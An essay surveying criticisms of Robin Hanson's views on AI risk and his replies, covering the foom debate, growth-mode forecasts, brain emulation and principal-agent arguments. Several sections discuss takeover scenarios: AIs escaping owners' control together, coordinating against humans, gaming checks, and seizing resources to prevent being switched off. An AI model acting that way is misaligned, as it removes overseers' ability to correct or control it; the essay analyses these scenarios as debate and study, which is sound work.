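# Criticisms of Robin Hanson's Views on AI, and His Replies

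## What Hanson argues about AI

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects artificial intelligence to transform the world economy. But he thinks that fears of losing control of it rest mostly on an unlikely scenario, and that work to address them should wait. Before turning to economics, he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to his university profile page, *Robin D. Hanson*. His dispute with people who fear AI began in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

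### The 2008 exchange

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools each of which helps to improve the others. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself, repeat the cycle of improvement until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

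The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what was coming long before most people did, but he never came close to taking over anything. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team with an AI should do better.

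Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was missing its most important link. Better software helped Engelbart's colleagues work, but it didn't change their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements, so each gain could make the next one easier. Yudkowsky wrote that such a system stays flat below some threshold and goes "FOOM" above it. "Foom" became the name for a scenario in which one small AI project improves itself so fast that it overpowers the rest of the world.

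Speed matters to the foom scenario, but less than the name suggests. Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over which kind would come first. Hanson guessed that it would be the em, or whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as the person would. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write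 an AI directly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most over foom. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Their estimates differed because Hanson relied on ideas that students of economic growth had applied to many past cases, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had largely worked out himself. Yudkowsky defended his ideas by arguing that human brains had done the inventing in every case the economists had studied.

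### Five premises

Since then, Hanson has made his case in many posts and interviews. He gathered much of it in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), which he wrote after a period when, he says, people in the AI risk debate had stopped engaging with him. His argument has five premises.

1. AI will probably bring a great speed-up in economic growth, and it will come through many competing suppliers. In 2008 Hanson guessed that an economy run on machine intelligence might double every week to month, where the present one takes about fifteen years. He did not expect one supplier to collect the proceeds. In the debate he listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor in a new technology pulls ahead of the others. The lead grows when early wins make later wins easier, or when quality turns on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when firms depend on one another for inputs, work to shared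 standards and cannot keep their secrets. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, which is about as large a lead as there could be. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, and Hanson put this down mainly to information leaking more easily, a trend he took as a good sign for the future.

2. Innovations are small relative to the world economy, so foom is possible but very unlikely. The technical word here is lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. Hanson grants that progress in a narrow field is often lumpy. But jumps in many narrow fields add up to something smoother, and "mental tasks" is a broader field than energy or transport, so a breakthrough that lifted one project far above everyone else at mental tasks in general would have to be extraordinarily big. By his count in 2008, no more than three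 bursts of mutually reinforcing improvement in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. A passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, describes what foom would need instead: a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation in the architecture of AI software. Hanson accepts that evolution probably left large improvements in the design of minds undiscovered. In 2008 he saw no argument that anyone would find many of them quickly, or that a mind's architecture counts for more than the mass of particular things it knows.

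3. Controlling AI resembles controlling firms, armies and officials. Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem: it is hard to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own. Shareholders have this trouble with managers, and governments have it with generals. Those in charge usually take something for themselves, and now and then they seize the whole organisation, but Hanson thinks that competition keeps the losses tolerable. He treats misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, as more of the same. Superior intelligence on the agent's side does not alarm him much either. He regards firms and governments as already far more intelligent than individual people, and sees little sign that people have become worse off over the last few centuries because such bodies took over many roles.

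4. People learn best how to control a technology from systems in use. Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people will know more about the problem later and resources spent now are not available then. This is a rule with exceptions. He wants a compelling reason for each of them, and the arguments he had heard by 2019 had not given him one.

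5. Our descendants' values would differ from ours even without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson reasoned that human cultures are very plastic, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise greatly. Descendants with other values, beliefs and habits are therefore what he expects in any case, and in that sense the future "was never going to be aligned".

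Hanson's argument depends more on the second premise than on the others, because competition cannot restrain an AI that has outgrown all its competitors, and nobody can learn from a system in use if its first failure leaves no chance to correct it. The fifth premise is a separate matter, since it concerns what people would lose if AIs displaced them. A critic could accept that values will drift and still think foom likely, or could share Hanson's doubts about foom but reject his views on control.

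### The default scenario

In the 2022 post, Hanson asked what the future would look like if AI turned out to be a technology like energy or transport. In this scenario, many suppliers sell AI systems with similar abilities at similar prices. Those abilities rise gradually, no faster than customers can put them to use. Each system is, on average, about as specialised as a human worker, and AI firms differ in the tasks their systems perform. Machines slowly displace people from one task after another, starting in rich and flexible places. People who invest in AI gain on average, while those who invest in whatever it replaces may lose money. People mostly deal with problems as they appear, not far in advance.

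When he wrote this, Hanson put AI's share of the economy at under 5% and thought it had a long way to go. He also described the machine learning systems of the day as similar in ability, gradually improving, and not remotely inclined to mount a coup. Those observations are about 2022, but the scenario itself rests on the older claim that broad technologies do not advance in large jumps.

People today help and hurt one another as employers and employees, customers and suppliers, politicians and citizens, or soldiers in opposing armies. As AIs take over these roles, Hanson expects them to help and hurt people in much the same ways, with most harm occurring within these relations. Competition limits that harm, since a worker can leave a bad employer, a tenant can leave a bad landlord, and each army must take all the others into account. He sees no reason for AI to weaken these limits, because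 a clever AI would compete with other AIs and humans would have AI advisers of their own.

Hanson's example of losing control is a taxi firm that hires an AI to do its scheduling. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, or stopped taking them where they wanted to go, the firm would notice quickly and could then fire the AI and replace it.

This case is easy because the failure is obvious almost at once and the scheduler has no power that would help it keep its job. Hanson also considers harder cases. An AI that ran the whole taxi firm might stop answering to investors, and an AI that ran an army might stop answering to its government. The owners could perhaps cut off some outside supplies, but he concedes that the AI might do substantial damage before the shortage stopped it.

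Hanson sees no reason to worry much more about losing a firm or an army to an AI than to a group of humans. He finds it reassuring that such takeovers are familiar. Human managers and officers also stage coups, and the usual methods of preventing them mostly seem to work. He also does not think such losses spread far, since an owner who loses control of one firm poses no special threat to the owner of another. Losing control of a car, plane or nuclear power plant may harm bystanders, but there Hanson would rely on legal liability, with insurance large enough to cover the damage.

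That comparison holds only while the AI is a small part of the world. Liability insurance works only if a court and a solvent insurer remain after the accident, and rival armies deter a rogue one only if their strength is comparable. Hanson acknowledges this, presenting the whole scenario as what follows if AI spreads and advances as past technologies did. He ends by asking why AI should be so much lumpier than they were, and why anyone should treat AI risk as a priority now if it is not. He was puzzled that many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still thought work on AI risk was urgent. He did not object to small groups exploring unlikely dangers on small budgets, but he regretted that so many of the people willing to take the long-term future seriously had made foom their default scenario.

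### Vast change, and the critics

Hanson thinks AI will eventually be important. In 2023 he expected the rate of technological and economic change to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so, and he did not promise that this would be pleasant. He thought humans displaced by AI might retire and live off their investments, but he called such hopes "far from assured" if a decade came to hold as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. A writer at Econlib, an economics site, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) would arrive gradually if at all, and was surprised that he so readily granted it could come. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 Quillette essay for general readers, Hanson begins with humans introducing "a new kind of being" into the world. He then likens the fear of AI to "othering", the old habit of marking out a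 group for suspicion or domination because it seems dangerously different.

The disagreement between Hanson and his critics may stem from how different they think AI is from earlier technologies. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* said the crux of the entire disagreement was how far one can assume that AI is special. Hanson's main critics all think it is, though they apply this view to different parts of the debate.

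Yudkowsky has kept to his side of the argument, and in 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, the first two thirds of the book roughly follow the story told on blogs between 2005 and 2008. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". Liron Shapira, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, argued with Hanson at length in 2024 over whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction in the near term. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addressed the charge of othering in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*,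 a 2024 essay series about how far people may rightly try to steer the values of those who come after them.

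## Whether history can predict how AI arrives

Hanson makes four claims about how AI will arrive, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right. He expects economic growth to speed up enormously, the gains to spread across many competitors, and brain emulation to come before other kinds of human-level AI. He also thinks this change is probably many decades away. His best-known evidence for the speed-up comes from fitting curves to two million years of economic history.

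### The growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) started from economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world output. Nobody recorded output for most of the period they cover, so De Long inferred it from population, since consumption per person hardly changed until recently. Hanson replaced the oldest entries with newer estimates, leaving 54 data points. He then looked for growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. In a May 2000 revision, he reported that a sum of four exponential curves matched the series with an average error of 1.8%. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

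The table gives the jumps between these modes. The last column shows the doubling time that would follow today's fifteen years if the next jump were the same size.

| Jump | Doubling time before and after | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 34 million to 230,000 years | 148 times | 5 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 230,000 to 860 years | 267 times | 3 weeks |
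| Farming to an unnamed middle mode | 860 to 58 years | 15 times | 1 year |
| Middle mode to industry | 58 to 15 years | 4 times | 4 years |
| Farming to industry, as one jump | 860 to 15 years | 57 times | 3 months |

In recent years Hanson has usually spoken of an economy that doubles every few months. If the doubling time fell from fifteen years to three months, growth would speed up by a factor of 60, almost exactly as much as it did in the shift from farming to industry. The economy would then be sixteen times larger after a year, whereas doubling every fifteen years means growth of about 4.7% a year.

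Getting a three-month doubling time from this history requires assuming that a faster mode is possible and that its jump will resemble the earlier ones. It also requires treating the shift from farming to industry as a single jump. If the 58-year mode was real, the two latest jumps were much smaller, and the next doubling time would be one to four years.

Hanson suspected that the 58-year mode was only there because a plain sum of curves cannot describe a slow transition. So he tried another way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

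C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the two modes add up. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and an *a* near zero makes the change very gradual. Hanson's best fit had an *a* of 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which mostly complemented farming. This version needs only three economic modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and it predicts a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson preferred it, although its squared error was only 8.5% smaller. The world economy has yet to reach the model's 6.3-year doubling time for industry.

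The same data therefore allow anything from under two weeks to four years, depending on the formula and on which past jump one assumes will repeat. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short message posted online, gave a range of one month to four years, which seems a fairer summary than any single figure. In one abstract of the growth paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

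Hanson tested the method on older data. Using figures up to 1900, the four-curve model forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model forecast 22-fold growth, mainly because it had full industrial growth arriving around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his estimates were less reliable for timing than for growth rates. The test is encouraging, but industrial growth was already under way in 1900, and it is harder to forecast a growth mode that has not begun.

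Hanson has a second reason, independent of prehistory, for expecting the economy to double in months. Factories and machine shops today take roughly one to three months to make machines equal in value and variety to their own. If machines also supplied the labour, the whole economy might grow at about that pace. His colleague Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling was an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence it required.

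### Whether the trend covers AI

Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that similar-looking cases predict one another only if they have the same causes. Past projects are a good guide to how late the next one will be because the same things delay all of them. The economists' cases also shared a cause, the human brain, but a growth rate measured while the brain stayed fixed may be little help in predicting what happens once whatever does the inventing starts to change.

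Hanson thinks this makes exceptions too easy to claim, since anyone can describe a coming change as unlike all earlier ones. He wants critics to justify the exception with a theory that has already worked on other cases.

Critics also say that Hanson himself has too few cases. A commenter on his March 2023 restatement of his views said that three data points could predict a fourth only with massive error bars. The problem is slightly worse, because three economic modes have only two jumps between them. Hanson gets a third jump by including animal brains. When Shapira objected in their 2024 debate that this switched measures, Hanson said he was happy to drop it.

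The curves also describe total world output, so they would look the same whether one firm or ten thousand produced the new growth. Hanson needs a separate argument to show that the gains will spread. In 2023 he argued that in each past transition large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. Another commenter disputed this, saying that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, farming took off among at most a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry started with a few million in Britain. The commenter added that other hominids are gone, apart from some shared genes. The rise of humans is the commenter's strongest example, because other hominids could not copy a human brain, while neighbouring peoples could copy farming and industry. Yudkowsky worries that AI will be more like the brain.

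Liron Shapira criticized the method itself in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He used the example of asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. Nobody would object that a bomb works in minutes while economic transitions have always taken years. We would work out what the blast does, and only then decide whether economic trends were relevant. Shapira argued that Hanson gives no rule for when a trend applies, so in practice people must reason about causes first. He accepted that past cases help correct known biases, such as optimism about deadlines, but did not see why they should constrain predictions about the future in general.

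In the comments, Hanson replied that Shapira called his way of estimating rates arbitrary but offered no alternative and appealed only to uncertainty. Shapira answered that the space of possible AI designs contains fairly simple ones that can plan effectively for almost any goal, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long. But this argument is about what is possible, and it doesn't give a rate either. The bomb example shows that a trend in growth cannot rule out a catastrophe with a different cause, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

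In 2024 Shapira asked what someone using Hanson's method could have predicted at the dawn of humanity. Hanson said that an observer could have noticed early humans spreading innovations faster than other animals and predicted some acceleration, though probably not its separate steps. He admitted that he was very uncertain about AI, but asked how uncertainty led to a 50% chance of everyone dying within a generation. He plans to track the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people, because past accelerations began visibly and he expects the next one to take something like five years. In his written commentary on the debate, Shapira compared people who wait for the jobs data to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution. The tigers might have had decades of warning, but a species that adapts through its genes needs far longer. During the debate, Shapira had also argued that humans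 escaped the ecosystem that once kept them in check. Hanson answered that other species a million years ago were very poor at monitoring and coordinating their actions, and had no councils or enforcement agencies to look out for trouble.

### Lumpiness

Hanson's main reason for not treating AI as an exception is that small jumps average out over a wide field. For example, if a field has 100 equal parts that advance independently, progress in the whole field typically fluctuates about a tenth as much, proportionally, as progress in one part. But this doesn't hold if one discovery advances all the parts at once.

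*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a long assessment of the debate written about fifteen years after it began in 2008, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to differ so much that they could hardly share what they learned or use one another's improvements. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other technologies. They did converge, largely on a kind of neural network called the transformer, and the assessment counts this clearly in his favour. It also credits him on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, whereas progress after 2012 depended on a rapid increase in the computing power used for training.

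Convergence on shared methods supports Hanson's view of how AI spreads among firms, because a method that works everywhere is hard for one firm to keep to itself. But it weakens his averaging argument, because a better transformer can improve speech recognition, language and image recognition together. Progress across mental tasks is therefore much less independent than progress across, say, farming and shipping. AI could improve in large jumps across many tasks at once and still spread evenly across companies, whereas foom would require one project to keep such a jump to itself.

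Shapira offered a reason why one project might get ahead. In the debate, Hanson said that the spread of innovations had usually mattered more for growth than their invention. Shapira pointed out that innovations would spread inside one giant AI in under a millisecond. Hanson had earlier commented on Shapira's post that the giant AI exists only after foom, so its powers cannot explain how it got ahead. This seems a good reply.

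Hanson's estimate that the chance of doom is below 1% also depends on whether events are independent. In the debate he listed seven things that must all happen, including a huge and rapid improvement, a failure of monitoring, and no effective opposition from other AIs. If each had a 50% chance and none affected the others, the chance of all seven would be 0.8%. Shapira objected that almost any position can be made to look unlikely by splitting it up like this, and Hanson asked what common cause would bring all seven about. In his commentary Shapira answered that a system that had improved by orders of magnitude and had its own goals would probably evade monitoring too. Rapid improvement is an obvious candidate for a common cause of several of the events, so 0.8% is too low for anyone who already finds foom plausible. Hanson doesn't find it plausible, and multiplying the probabilities adds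 little to that disagreement.

### Brain emulation and the date

The growth argument does not depend on brain emulations, or "ems", but Hanson devoted a book to them, *The Age of Em* (2016). He argued that employers could copy their best em workers at will, so wages would fall to roughly the cost of the hardware that ran them. Some ems would think a thousand times faster than people. The economy might double every month, week or even day, and people who had investments would grow very rich while doing almost none of the work. The era might last only a year or two. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and in at least 10% regardless.

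Hanson put ems about a century away. For AI written from scratch, he relied on experienced researchers, who told him that their own fields had come only 5–10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, reported the estimate as at least 400 years.

Alexander liked the book but thought Hanson had applied different standards of evidence to AI and brain scanning. Surveys of AI researchers generally put AI less than fifty years away, but Hanson preferred his own informal conversations. For brain scanning, he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked a single neuroscientist. Hanson also argued that more research funding buys much less than a proportional increase in progress, but the study he cited was about crop productivity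 and government money. Alexander also made a historical objection that he considered very Hansonian, which was that engineers usually build a working machine before anyone understands the biology. Cars do not have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. Attempts to simulate even a nematode, a worm with only a few neurons, had mostly failed.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that in the book he had claimed more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems came next than on how likely that was. He then discussed whether the em world would be a good one, but did not answer the criticism of his AI estimate. In April 2022, Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning had progressed much faster than uploading, which made Hanson's scenario less likely and probably made his position less relevant than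 in 2008. The conclusion about relevance is too broad, since the arguments about lumpiness apply to any software. In 2023, Hanson wrote that the next transition might come through ems or through "more alien forms" of AI.

Hanson has also bet on brain emulations as the route to human-level AI. His bet with Joshua Fox will be settled when human-level machine intelligence first controls more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. If most of the machines' share then belongs to minds derived from emulations, Fox will owe Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund on the day of the bet is worth by then. Matthew Barnett made a similar bet with Hanson and posted it as a forecasting question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In an October 2024 copy of the question page, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance.

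That seems about right. Hanson's mistake was small in 2008, when he thought ems only slightly more likely than other human-level AI to come first, but it had become large by 2016, when he expected ems to come centuries earlier.

His dates have moved later. In 1998 he thought a faster mode might come within about fifty years. The growth paper's sample dates included 2032, 2066 and 2162. By March 2023 he was writing of "the next few centuries", and in 2024 he told Shapira it was not at all crazy to think that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

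Some of his shorter-term scepticism proved right. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) gave 12-to-1 odds that labour's share of US income, then 58%, would not fall below 40% by 2025, staking $1,200 against $100 from Chris Hallquist. On 1 January 2025 he announced that he had won but could not find Hallquist. He had also offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware, then 1.56% of the US economy by the latest figure, would not exceed 5% by 2025. Such bets test whether an automation boom would arrive within a decade, and they provide little evidence about later years.

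Slow forecasts have done badly since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An estimate of 200 to 400 years for human-level AI now looks untenable. Hanson's claim about jobs in 2100 is harder to dismiss, because employers may not use AI for everything it can do.

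### Pace and concentration in late 2026

AI abilities are growing fast enough to fit one of Hanson's faster modes. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. US economic growth looks ordinary by comparison. Axios reported in November that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour 2.1% above the year before.

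These figures are compatible with Hanson's model, but ordinary growth in 2026 isn't evidence for it. Hanson wrote that some activities often grow much faster than the economy around them, and that almost all slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, he wrote, one changes the economy so deeply that everything else speeds up to match. In his illustration of the next transition, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous level in the year before anyone notices it.

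Economists mostly doubt that the change will come soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, with 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen that US output per person will not rise by 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Those odds imply a 20% chance of such a year. Even sustained growth of 15% would double output only every five years, far slower than every three months. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their prior beliefs, which was also true of Hanson and Yudkowsky in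 2008.

On concentration, the evidence so far favours Hanson. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released earlier that month. A tie between two firms is far more concentrated than Hanson's world of many suppliers, but it is still evidence against one project leaving the rest behind. However, the comparison covers only public models, and a firm could be further ahead with an unreleased one.

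*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives better evidence for the feedback that Yudkowsky described. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In March 2023, Hanson added a note to his restatement arguing that predicting text as well as humans do would not be enough for foom. To even attempt it, he wrote, a system would need to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures, and it might still fail. AI that speeds up research brings that condition closer. But fast progress overall is not the same as foom, because if OpenAI's research speeds up as much as Anthropic's, neither firm leaves the other behind.

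## Whether misaligned AI is an ordinary control problem that can wait

If no AI project gets far ahead of the others, misaligned AIs will work for many competing owners. Hanson thinks those owners would face a somewhat worse version of a familiar control problem, and that they will be better able to solve it than anyone is today.

### Control rents

Hanson calls what leaders take at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers "leader rents"; a more general term is control rents. In his March 2023 restatement on Overcoming Bias, he used the size of these rents as a rough measure of how badly people control organisations now. He wrote that rents are higher at non-profits and publicly held companies than at privately held ones, and that people culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, typically pay more. In his view, competition still keeps the rents tolerable.

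Hanson allowed that AI could make control harder, because humans would be slower and less competent than the AIs working for them, and some AIs would be more culturally distant from their owners than human managers are. Even so, he thought people could tolerate rents two to four times as high and still have "a rich and growing future". Ventures would occasionally suffer something like a coup, but humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world.

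Suppose, for illustration, that human managers take 5% of output and AI managers would take 20%. Everyone else's share would fall from 95% to 80%, so with total output unchanged they would get about 16% less. Growth at today's rate would make up the loss in under four years, and an economy that doubled every three months would make it up in about three weeks.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI ventures of equal size, and each has a 1% chance per year of escaping its owners' control. If they escape independently, owners lose about ten ventures in a typical year, or 1% of the economy. But if all 1,000 run on the same model and share a flaw that makes them escape together, owners face a 1% chance each year of losing everything, or about 40% over fifty years. Hanson's argument therefore depends on AIs failing separately. Moderate rents are not evidence that they will, because rents could stay at 20%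 right up until they all escaped.

In 2022, Hanson asked why experts who reject foom still fear AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on *AI 2027*, replied that plenty of people who expect smooth progress still worry about AI coups. He argued that AIs might have similar values because they are copies of one model. Even AIs with different aims might side with one another, because humans would become less useful as allies every year. Kokotajlo pointed out that European powers divided up much of the world even though they constantly fought each other.

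Hanson could believe that AIs would become powerful, but he doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had also mentioned that humans ganged up on horses. Hanson answered that horses didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse.

Kokotajlo then imagined an island, Atlantis, whose people start hiring Europeans in 1500 but have laws against learning how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. He found it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control just because the Europeans had started out as their servants. The story is a good reply to the point about service, but Kokotajlo assumed that the Europeans would act as one group, which Hanson doubted.

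### The dispute with Christiano

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already described a catastrophe without foom in *What failure looks like* (2019). It begins with the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help him work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. In his scenario, as machines get better at pursuing measurable goals, companies profit by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. There may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

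Christiano also feared that some AI systems would come to seek influence for its own sake and would game whatever standard people used to check them. Eventually many systems might fail at once. An automated company might make off with the money, and an automated police force might seize resources to stop anyone from switching it off.

Hanson replied the same year in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's argument did not fit what economists know about agents, people paid to act for someone else (the "principal"). Agents can earn extra when their principals and rivals can't see everything the agents know and do. Hanson found it plausible that principals' losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI doubles what people get done, it may also double what they lose to their agents, but they would still come out ahead. Christiano seemed to be claiming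 that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up catastrophically worse off.

The research lists many things that make agents harder to control, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and easy coordination among agents, but not intelligence. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who must hire people to manage a kingdom. He saw no reason to think the child would do worse with smarter candidates, and suspected the opposite. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different had to argue for it.

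Hanson's list contains a reason to worry, since easy coordination among agents would make the 1,000 ventures dangerous. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong criticized Hanson's argument on another ground, that its conclusion depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain the agents. For example, a child monarch's ministers have to worry about courts and other nobles.

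The most thorough answer came from Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (2020). They asked Christiano whether the scenario implied enormous rents, and he said it didn't. He said AIs would earn ordinary rents and gradually build up wealth and influence, and the main damage would come later, from how they used them. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an employee who buys a gun with their wages and later shoots the employer. A model of wages and shirking doesn't cover that harm.

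Christiano had already told Hanson in 2019 that the scenario was not about an agency problem. Hanson told AI Impacts that September that this had baffled him, because he had thought agency problems were the whole point of Christiano's post. He said that if the worry was about a change in who held the wealth, any large social change could cause that. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's original reading was reasonable, since Christiano's post seemed to suggest that people would become worse off in absolute terms.

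Carlier and Davidson also asked whether the economics could rule out the older fear that an AI would do something disastrous its owner had not thought of. In an example they cited from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine told to reverse ocean acidification does so with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all models of agents assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. This assumption excludes Russell's case, so the modest losses in these models are not evidence against it.

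Even after consulting several specialists, Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Principal-agent models are also brittle, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. They concluded that findings about human agents do not transfer easily to AI, but they thought new models could help estimate the rents AIs would earn. Those rents might rise if AIs did work that was hard to monitor, or fall because copies of an AI would compete with one another.

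Hanson objected in the comments that they had overstated his claim. He said he had argued only that the burden of argument was on his critics, not that the research was strong evidence against high rents. He also thought that anyone could dismiss any theory by complaining about its assumptions. He noted that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, and said that if existing models missed something important about this ignorance, critics should build better ones. Carlier answered that, according to the economists they had asked, the results of such models just reflect what one assumes about the principal's ignorance. Hanson replied that supply and demand is also a simple model, and it is useful.

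Hanson is right that intelligence alone does not make an agent harmful. But the research he cites includes little work on agents much more capable than their principals, so the lack of findings about them is weak evidence of safety. Someone deciding how much to spend on precautions also needs an estimate of how likely harm is, which a rule about who must argue first doesn't provide.

Researchers have since adopted Hanson's principal-agent framing without sharing his optimism. In a 2023 experiment, Phelps and Ranson found that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. They posted a summary under Hanson's essay. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have definitions for much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own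 goals.

### Waiting

Even if AI agents turned out to be unusually hard to control, Hanson would not conclude that people should work on the problem early. He argues that people would know more later, and would have more to spend if they invested the money now. In 2023 he wrote that people in the year 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. In 2019 he gave AI Impacts a similar example of people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. He also worried that raising alarm too early would lead the public to ignore the subject by the time it mattered.

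His other reason is that caution can do great harm. Hanson fears that slowing AI down might prevent progress that supporters of a slowdown often assume it would only delay. In his view, regulation driven by fear of nuclear disaster has blocked most of the potential of nuclear power for seventy years. He also thinks that slowing AI enough to prepare for it might require a dangerous degree of central control. He would rather save the money that preparation would take, or spend it on better control of existing organisations. For example, he suggests decision markets, in which traders bet on what would follow from each option.

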